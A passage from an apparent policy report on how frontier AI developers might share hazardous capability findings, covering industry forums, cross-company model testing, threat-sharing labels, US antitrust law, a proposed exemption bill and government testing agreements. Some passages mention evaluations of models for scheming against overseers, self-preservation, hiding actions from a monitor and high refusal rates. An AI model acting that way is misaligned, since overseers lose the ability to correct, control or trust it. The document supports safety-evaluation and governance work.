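In April 2026 Bloomberg reported the most specific known use of the channel. It said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to exchange information on adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. The version published by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment. According to The Decoder's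 *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, Anthropic had named the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as being involved in the practice.

The exchange has a commercial purpose as well as a safety one, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed person, reported that US officials estimated unauthorized distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. It is unclear whether the companies are sharing under the March 2025 agreement, although attempts to extract a model's abilities could plausibly count as threats. The case is good evidence that rivals will cooperate through the forum against a common competitor. Sharing Developer A's finding would be a harder test of cooperation, because A would bear the risk and B would get much of the benefit.

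### Letting a rival run the tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried another approach. Each company kept its own tests and ran them on the other's models. They gave each other access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model, so neither handed over its model weights. Both relaxed some of the external filters that would otherwise have blocked the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

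Most of these tests measured how the models tend to behave. OpenAI tested whether Claude followed the right instructions when two sets conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed against the people in charge of it. Anthropic looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine human oversight. The exercise shows that rivals can arrange access to each other's models. Neither company ran an uplift trial, so it doesn't show that they can handle a result like developer A's.

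The companies published their results on the same day in late August. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in a test for invented facts, while its own models answered more and made more errors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it would like to cooperate with simulated requests for help with serious crimes, including making biological weapons. A company might have found the same problems in its own models, but readers have more reason to believe a competitor that had to show its work to the company it was criticizing. Both companies warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, partly because each knew its own models much better than the other's.

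The joint exercise was a pilot that gave neither company an ongoing right of access to the other's models. At about the time it ended, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's wider commercial access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken terms that forbid customers from using the model to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, and an OpenAI co-founder said the dispute was unrelated to the joint tests. Even so, a company that relies on an ordinary customer account for safety testing could lose access in a commercial dispute. A separate testing agreement, with its own accounts and an end date, would prevent that.

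The idea came up again in September 2026, when Elon Musk proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026).

In cross-testing, developer A would run its trial on developer B's model. B would get a result directly comparable with A's, from a team that already knows the procedure. But A could not keep the test secret from B, because the participants would type their questions into a model running on B's servers, and a hundred people asking about the same procedure would soon reveal the test. A would also learn how good B's unreleased model is. Cross-testing seems better suited to automated tests, which take hours or days and which the companies can repeat on each new version.

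### Sharing centers in other industries

Banks, hospitals and power companies have had a similar problem for decades, since they compete with each other, or at least have no duty to help each other, but face the same hackers. Many of them belong to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which collects threat reports from companies in one industry and warns the rest. In the United States, the idea dates to a 1998 presidential directive, and the financial industry opened its center the following year.

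Suppose a bank's security team finds a new piece of malicious software. The team reports it to the center, which may let the bank remain anonymous. Analysts compare the report with others, remove anything that identifies the bank and send an alert to members. The alert might include the address of a server that the software contacts, which members' systems can often block automatically. The bank doesn't benefit directly from its own report, but it receives warnings from hundreds of other members in return.

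Two parts of this are difficult to copy for hazardous AI findings. Anonymity protects a sender among thousands of members, but if one of the forum's six members sends an unsigned description of a powerful unreleased model, the other five could probably guess whose it is. And while a malicious server address is harmless to share and goes out of date quickly, Developer A's method takes an expert to interpret and could stay dangerous for years.

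AI developers could more easily adopt another practice of these centers. Security teams mark what they send with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share an item. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol and issued the current version in 2022. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the item more widely has to ask the sender first.

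| Label | Who may see the item | What developer A might mark this way |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The sentence linking the stand-in task to a weapon, if a named specialist needs it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | The task sheet, marking scheme and elicitation techniques |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and clients of the organization who need to know | A warning that a cloud customer must act on |
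| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | General advice on running such a trial |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The verdict and score, once published |

A sender who is new to the labels can easily choose the wrong one. Plain amber allows an item to leave the recipient's organization, which is rarely what developer A wants. Green is worse if A doesn't specify a community, because the protocol then defaults to the whole cybersecurity community.

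The labels limit who may see an item but not what they do with it, and they have no legal force of their own. The forum's nine uses restrict the purpose but don't cover whether an engineer at developer B may forward the message to a colleague. Developer A could therefore put both a label and the permitted uses at the top of its message, for example "TLP:AMBER+STRICT, for model evaluations and safeguards only". The forum's public accounts don't mention the protocol or suggest that members can't use it.

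The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, led by the Department of Homeland Security together with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The plan set no opening date, and the center does not appear to be operating. It would share intelligence on AI security threats among critical industries such as energy and finance. This could help warn a power company about an attack on its AI systems, but the plan did not describe a way for one developer to send another the results of a weapons-related test.

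### The standards body that three developers are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing a new organization that some readers may expect to take over this work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it in July 2026 as a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). FINRA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

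According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in talks about a standards body by mid-September, and the talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

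The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and they then decided to go ahead without the government. They tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* and Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Both accounts rest on unnamed sources.

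According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, the planned body would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors, set rules for reporting safety incidents and define how developers carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, and some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for all the testing that frontier models need. Their concern is reasonable, since CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

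In September the plans were still at an early stage. The group had a list of possible leaders but had not approached all of them, and it had not decided who could join. Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. 李 also reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was doubtful, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organization.

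There is no public sign that the companies had founded the body by early December. On 29 September, they signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, lists the main steps since September, including the accord but no new standards body. The body's absence from the list is still consistent with a launch in early 2027.

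Even if the launch goes ahead, developer A may not be able to use the body to send its finding, because none of the body's reported functions is to pass capability findings between companies. The body could help indirectly, because developers who follow the same testing standards could more easily interpret each other's results.

### Choosing a route

The table compares these routes for a finding like developer A's. It also includes a direct agreement between two companies, which needs no institution.

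| Route | Speed | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Open to members now; no published delivery times | Six companies | From a short warning to a full method, as the sender chooses |
| Cross-testing | Weeks or months, most of it spent on agreeing access and running tests | Two companies | High, because the tester sees how the model behaves |
| An ISAC like those of other industries | Minutes to days for a technical warning | Hundreds or thousands of organizations | Low |
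| Planned standards body | Unavailable until it launches | Three founders, with membership undecided | Unknown |
| Direct agreement | As fast as two legal departments | Two companies | As much as both accept |

The routes work best together. Developer A could send the verdict and score to every forum member at once, since each may be about to release a similar model. It could then give the task sheet only to those who commit to repeating the test. This would warn every member while limiting the number of copies of the task sheet. If B's trial produces a very different result, the two companies could agree to test each other's models to find out whether the difference comes from the models or the testers.

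A developer outside the forum has fewer choices. It can ask to join the pilot for non-members, though the forum has announced no start date. Meanwhile, it can propose a confidentiality agreement to one rival and borrow the forum's nine uses as a starting point. The agreement should also settle who may read the material, whether the recipient may tell a government, how long the duties last and what happens if someone breaks them, none of which the forum's public accounts cover. Drafting the agreement before it has a finding will save the company weeks.

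An outsider can report a jailbreak or other security flaw to the address that large developers keep for this purpose. These reporting programs are designed for flaws in the recipient's own products, so they suit capability findings poorly, and the staff who read the reports may not know what to do with the results of a laboratory trial. A government testing institute is probably a better choice for capability findings, and it is open to companies outside the forum, such as xAI.

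Developers outside the forum also need a way to receive warnings. A small developer that is about to release a strong model can make itself easier to warn by publishing the name of a person responsible for hazardous findings and a secure way to reach them. It may still hear nothing, because other companies will hesitate to send a dangerous method to a developer they don't know. Chinese developers are in the most difficult position, because three of the forum's members have been using the forum to detect copying by Chinese competitors. Warnings may have to reach them through their government, and may not reach them at all.

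## What antitrust law lets competitors tell each other

Antitrust law stops competitors from cooperating at their customers' expense, so a developer's lawyers will check whether it allows a message before the developer sends it to a competitor. American law very probably lets one developer tell another that a model helped 30 people in 100 finish a laboratory task. Discussing what each company will do about its release date in response is far riskier, and much of the recent argument in Washington has been about whether Congress should protect such discussions.

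### Agreements that restrain trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, because a customer who signs with one supplier has less reason to buy from another, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. The section applies only to agreements between separate parties, so a developer does not break it by delaying a model on its own, whatever its reasons.

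Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal in themselves, or "per se." A plaintiff only has to prove that the competitors made the agreement, and the court will not consider arguments that the price was fair or the motive good.

Courts judge most other agreements by their actual effects, an approach called the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can then explain how it helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have worked just as well.

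An agreement that limits competition is hard to defend on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and a defendant could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

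If two developers agree to slow down because racing each other is unsafe, their justification is close to the one the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), that competition itself would endanger public safety. They have a stronger legal position if they exchange test results so that each can build a safer product, because better products are an ordinary benefit of competition.

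Company lawyers are cautious because the penalties are severe. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years. Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for per se offenses, but customers who lose money can sue for three times their loss.

### When an exchange of information breaks the law

Competitors can break Section 1 of the Sherman Act without agreeing on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted a particular customer. They supplied about 90 percent of the boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern United States. They had not promised to match each other's prices, but the Supreme Court found that the exchange kept prices steadier than competition would have, in a market with few large sellers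 and a standard product.

Nine years later, in *United States v. United States Gypsum*, the Court said that such exchanges are not illegal per se and can even help a market work. It told judges to look mainly at the industry's structure and the nature of the information. Lower courts also ask how recent and specific the information is, and whether the public can see it.

Developers are in a weaker position under antitrust law because only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Whether they may share information therefore depends almost entirely on what kind of information it is. If developer A shares a score of 30 in 100 on a laboratory task, developer B learns nothing about what A will charge and has a reason to spend more on safeguards.

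The score also has commercial value, though, because it shows B that A has a strong unreleased model. If A has publicly promised to hold back any model that crosses its threshold until better safeguards are ready, B can also guess that A's launch will slip. A can't give the warning without giving B that clue, but it can avoid making the clue more precise, for example by not saying how many weeks the new safeguards will take.

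Suppose B receives the warning, repeats the test, gets a similar result and delays its model's release by six weeks to repair its filters. The law allows this because B made the decision on its own. Now suppose B's chief executive calls A's and offers to wait until March if A does the same. If A accepts, the two companies have agreed to limit output, and a court might well treat that agreement as illegal per se.

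These two cases can look much the same from outside. A customer who sues would point to two delays that followed a private exchange and ask the court to infer an agreement. Parallel delays alone would not prove an agreement. B's best protection is a dated internal record of its test results and the repairs it had to make, written before anyone complains.

### Guidance since 2014

A decade ago, companies had a similar worry about sharing information on cyberattacks, and some told the government that their lawyers had advised against sharing it with competitors. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement that the law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing." The statement concerned technical material, such as the signatures security teams use to recognize malicious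 software. The agencies distinguished this from information about prices, output or business plans, and thought properly designed sharing was unlikely to harm competition.

The statement described how the two agencies would use their own powers, so it couldn't stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under that law, private companies do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other against a cyber threat. A later section covers an audit of how much sharing took place under the Act.

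Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* suggests that the 2015 Act may have barely changed the law's limits but made them much clearer. This clarity was valuable because it let lawyers approve a whole class of messages in advance.

The Act covers only some of the information developer A holds. If A discovers how an intruder tried to reach its model weights, that information is an ordinary cyber threat indicator. The trial result is not an indicator, because it concerns what a person could do with the model's help, not an attack on a computer system. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because the Act covers methods of defeating a security control but defines such controls as protections for information systems, and a model's refusal to discuss weapons may not qualify.

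In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. The guidelines were not about AI, but they described how the agencies would analyze a joint project. They also included a safe harbor for most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. A safe harbor usually protects conduct from liability if it meets stated conditions, but under this one the agencies said only that they would not normally bring a case. The leading AI developers would probably have been too large to qualify, but the withdrawal still left them without a document that their lawyers could cite.

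In 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on replacing the guidelines. Several groups urged them to address AI security, including the research organization RAND and scholars at the American Enterprise Institute and the Mercatus Center, two think tanks that usually favor light regulation. In September Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. There was no public sign of a new statement by early December.

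### Two existing procedures

A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes its plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC offers advisory opinions through a similar process. Both often take months, according to Just Security. If A requested a letter the day it finished its trial, the answer could arrive after developer B's release, which is about seventeen weeks away.

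The delay matters less for a standing arrangement, because the Frontier Model Forum could describe a typical exchange of capability findings and request a letter before any member has a finding to send. The agencies can also work faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about joint work on Covid-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A letter would still not bind private plaintiffs. The department normally makes letters public, so the request should describe the kind of finding without including a real one.

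The other procedure comes from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress wrote for joint research ventures. It requires courts to judge these ventures under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement owe successful plaintiffs only their actual losses instead of triple that amount.

The research act would suit A and B if they signed a contract to run a trial together, but it works poorly for an unexpected finding, because a researcher who needs to warn a rival this week has no formal venture to register. The agencies also publish a notice that names the partners and describes their purpose in general terms. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's note on plans to slow development jointly, warns that the research act and similar laws give only partial protection. The act's definition of a joint venture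 largely excludes agreements about marketing or distributing products, so the act would probably not protect an agreement on a shared release date.

### The Schiff–Banks bill, clause by clause

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 5105, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, also from opposite parties, led it in the House. A one-page summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists Google, the advocacy group Encode AI and the health industry's information-sharing center among the bill's supporters.

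The bill copies the approach of the 2015 Act and applies it to six covered risks. The right-hand column shows invented examples of what developer A might send.

| Covered risk: AI could… | Example |
|---|---|
| Fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company they control, through theft, distillation or other means that pose a significant threat to national security | Signs that a Chinese company is copying A's model |
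| Substantially help someone develop or use a CBRN weapon or an offensive cyber weapon | The trial result |
| Disrupt critical infrastructure with a likely significant effect on security or public health | A test in which the model shut down a simulated power grid |
| Substantially weaken people's ability to monitor, control or switch off the AI | Logs of the model hiding its actions from a monitor |
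| Improve itself, or help other AI improve, so as to create a substantial risk of any of the above | Results of a test of automated AI research |
| Be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries | A way into the servers that hold the model weights |

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* defines a covered risk as "the potential" for AI to do one of these things. That wording helps developer A, whose trial used a harmless stand-in. A finding of no uplift would probably qualify too, because the bill protects information exchanged to test or evaluate a risk, and B may learn something from such a result.

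The bill would let two or more companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with it. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one company could lend another the people who ran its trial. "Exclusive" is defined loosely enough to allow other purposes if they make up only an insubstantial part of the action. Companies would not have to notify anyone first.

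**Coordinated delay.** Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce covered risks. They would first have to give the Justice Department written notice describing the specific risk and the planned restriction. The bill sets no waiting period and doesn't require the department's approval, so companies could in principle start the same day they send the notice. The sponsors' summary refers to advance notice before "any coordinated action," but the bill's text requires it only for delays and limits.

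The department would have to keep the notice secret from the public and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. The notice would still create another copy of the finding to protect, so Developer A could describe the risk in one sentence and leave out the transcripts.

A company that receives information would be protected only if it used the information for a covered security purpose and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. This condition resembles the list of permitted uses in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but adds a legal consequence. As the clause is written, if company A shared its elicitation techniques with company B and B gave them to a product team, B would lose its protection, while A would keep its own if it had acted in good faith.

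The information clause would not permit price fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. These exclusions do not apply to the clause on delay. That may be deliberate, since an agreement to hold back products already limits output, and banning everything that resembles a cartel could leave the clause with nothing to permit. Without the exclusions, the delay clause relies mainly on the "exclusive purpose" test to keep cartels out.

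**Burden of proof.** The protection would be an affirmative defense. A customer could still sue A, which would then have to prove that it more likely than not met the good-faith and exclusive-purpose requirements. A company could therefore pay for years of litigation to show that an exchange was lawful, so the protection is somewhat less reassuring than the bill's title for it, "antitrust exemption," suggests. The 2015 Act has no such clause.

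The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against companies that failed to prove their defense. The court could also grant one against companies that acted in good faith, if the Attorney General showed that their antitrust violation was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. For example, two American developers might withhold a model that power companies needed to find flaws in their own systems, just before a hostile government obtained an equally capable one.

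The bill borrows the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state laws to the extent they are consistent with federal law. It would not affect foreign law or other American laws that might restrict what is shared, such as export controls and the rules on classified information.

### What happened in Congress

The bill's sponsors could move faster by attaching it to the defense policy bill, which Congress passes every year and which often carries other measures, than by passing it separately. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations, but that step did not make the exemption law.

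The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A Senate vote to begin debate failed that month. On 2 December the two chambers were still negotiating, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining the defense bill with one to fund the government (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). As of 3 December, Congress had not passed a final defense bill, with or without the exemption.

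Renewal of the 2015 Act depended on the same negotiations. The Act's original term ended in September 2025, and it lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). In September 2026 a temporary funding law extended it to 11 December. The House's defense bill would extend it through 2035, and in a letter of 1 November, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

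The Act was therefore still in force on 3 December, with eight days left. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) listed government funding and the defense bill as unfinished that morning. Another temporary funding law seemed likely and could extend the Act, as September's had. If the Act lapses, earlier exchanges keep their protection, but companies sharing new threat information would have to rely on the 2014 statement and the rule of reason. A lapse would change little for developer A's trial result, which the Act probably never covered.

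Any bill not passed by 3 January dies when the new Congress begins and has to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Whitesides, one of the House sponsors, co-chairs a new AI safety caucus whose members plan to write AI bills. The idea may well return, but developer A cannot rely on it for a message that needs to go out this winter.

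### Whether developers need an exemption

An article in Just Security makes the main case for the bill. Its writers developed an earlier version of the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the sponsors. They argue that the present law depends so heavily on the facts of each case that a company lawyer can't give researchers general permission to call their counterparts at a rival. Researchers who have to request a legal review for every call may stop asking, and getting those reviews is even harder at a startup with one lawyer.

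Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, said in testimony quoted by Just Security that the forum's members had been conservative even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, so his account needs some independent support. The news in April that three members were exchanging information about distillation supports part of it. The news also contradicts Just Security's broader claim that American companies are not collaborating to stop the practice. Companies evidently can share information about who is copying them. Countering the copying is legally harder, because one obvious method is for several companies to refuse service to the same customer, and such a joint refusal can be an illegal boycott.

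Current and some former antitrust enforcers are mostly unconvinced that companies need an exemption. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, urged suspicion of companies that request both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought they were seeking barriers against new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Lina Khan, his predecessor, wrote that existing laws already apply to dangerous AI products.

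Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Woodward, who runs the division now, took a similar view and promised a meeting to any leading developer with a concern. He said that none had requested one as of 17 September. But by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

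AI developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" when he proposed slowing development in September. Days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver for such talks. Both statements appear in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

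Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates exchanging findings from agreeing to a delay. Ferguson was responding to a proposal to slow the industry down, while Kanter and Lehane were defending ordinary safety work. The Mondaq note makes the same distinction, finding that AI safety work resembles cyber threat sharing when it concerns vulnerabilities or misuse, but comes closer to legal limits when companies discuss capabilities, release timing or the pace of development.

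The enforcers' position on sharing findings seems legally right. A customer who sued A for sending B a laboratory score would have to show that the message harmed competition, and it is hard to see how it would. But Kanter's assurance doesn't much help a lawyer who has to approve a message, because a former official's opinion binds nobody. Written guidance from the two agencies would solve most of this problem. Private parties could still sue, as Just Security points out, though courts can treat such guidance as persuasive.

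Guidance would probably not be enough for an agreed delay. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. It published their answers anonymously in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed an exemption, and several wanted guidance or business review letters instead. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. Another argued that, after the *Professional Engineers* decision, agencies may not be able to weigh safety against harm to competition at all. If that respondent is right, only Congress can make an agreed delay reliably lawful, and opposing an exemption, as most of the panel did, means accepting that some useful delays will not happen.

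### European and British law

Developers that sell in the European Union must also follow its competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Companies can engage in a concerted practice without promising anything, by exchanging information that lets them predict each other's behavior.

In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough to break antitrust law. Five operators had met once, in 2001, and discussed, among other things, cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The Court also held that judges may presume a company that stays in the market has used what it learned. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks, the Court confirmed that an exchange of information can be a serious infringement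 even without a cartel, particularly if it reveals what rivals intend to do.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company that merely receives a rival's sensitive plans can be liable unless it objects or reports the contact. If developer A's message contains a launch date, developer B can't protect itself by ignoring it.

European law allows a restriction on competition that brings benefits if consumers receive a fair share of them, the restriction is necessary and enough competition remains. A and B would have to prove this themselves. British law, in Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998, works in much the same way, and authorities in both places can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has offered informal advice on environmental agreements between competitors since 2023. A similar service for AI safety would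 be useful, but the authority does not appear to offer one.

Exchanging hazardous test scores for safety purposes should be low-risk under UK and EU competition law, for the same reasons as in the United States. But S. 5105 would not protect an agreed delay under either, so a company that relied on the bill would need separate advice for its European business.

### Eight messages, from lower to higher risk

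The ratings below are judgments about the antitrust risk of messages between A and B, based on the cases and guidance above and assuming no exemption applies. They cover only antitrust risk, so the first few messages could still break a confidentiality agreement, privacy law or the rules on classified information.

| Message | Risk | Reason | How to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical signs of an attack on A's servers | Very low | The 2014 statement covers it, as does the 2015 Act while in force | Remove customers' personal details |
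| 2. A prompt that defeats A's safeguards | Low | It helps B repair its own product | Send it to security staff only |
| 3. The hazardous score and verdict | Low | It warns B of a danger and says nothing about prices | Leave out what A will do next |
| 4. The trial's method and task sheet | Low | B can use them to test its own model | Limit them to people who will run the test |
| 5. General benchmark scores of an unreleased model | Medium | They show how strong A's next product is | Send only scores that bear on the danger |
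| 6. The safeguards A plans to put on its product | Medium | They affect what customers can do, and a reply could turn into an agreement | Explain how a safeguard works, and let B choose its own |
| 7. A customer's name, with a request that B refuse it too | High | A joint refusal can be an illegal boycott | Share technical evidence of misuse, and decide separately |
| 8. The release date | High | It reveals future output and invites B to adjust its own | Do not send it |

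The third and eighth messages are easy to combine by accident. A researcher at A might write, "30 in 100 finished, so we're holding the launch until April," which adds a business plan to a warning. A reviewer can catch this by deleting everything about A's schedule and checking whether B could still act on the rest, as it nearly always could.

Developer A may learn developer B's launch date from the press, which is harmless. If a contact at B mentions the date in a call about the trial, A's staff should say they don't want such information, note the time and tell their lawyers, who can keep the date from anyone who plans products. A standing exchange can make such disclosures less likely by inviting only safety staff and having a lawyer approve the agenda.

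The companies can also avoid negotiating a delay with each other when a government asks for time to test. An executive order in 2026 called for a voluntary 30-day government review before the release of new frontier models. If government testers ask A and B separately for 60 days, each can accept for its own reasons without speaking to the other, and two separate answers to a government are not an agreement between competitors. But if A calls B to make sure that B will accept too, the companies are again discussing release dates.

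## Voluntary testing agreements with government institutes

A government tester can examine two developers' models without either company having to tell the other anything. CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain do most of this work. Developers sign agreements with both institutes voluntarily, and neither institute can force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

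### Who has signed with CAISI

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer now took part, but the five did not include Meta or Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum.

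The agreements cover tests before and after a model's release. NIST gave no breakdown of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned biology or how many produced worrying results.

Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests. CAISI convenes them in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the Commerce Department set up in November 2024. Its first members came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. A specialist at one of those laboratories may know whether developer A's harmless stand-in resembles the real step in weapon-making. But an agreement with CAISI is in practice an agreement with several agencies, so A should ask which ones before it sends a transcript.

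The May announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. White House officials had ordered the removal, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. In June they also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put a new executive order into effect, but CAISI continued testing. By November the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still had no permanent director, and two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated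 Press story carried by La Nación.

### How a test runs

Testers usually access the model through an API, so the weights stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models this way. To judge both the model and its safeguards, a tester needs the version that customers will get and one with the safeguards reduced or removed.

Suppose CAISI asks both versions the same 50 questions about developer A's stand-in procedure. The version without safeguards answers 41 correctly, while the customer version refuses 47 and answers 3. The 41 correct answers show that the model has the knowledge, and the 47 refusals show that the safeguards stop someone who asks directly. The test provides little evidence about whether they would stop someone who spends a week trying to get around them.

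The tester's questions can be hazardous too, particularly if a weapons agency helped to write them. Developers normally log what users type, so the agreement should state whether the developer may keep or read those logs. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which the next section covers.

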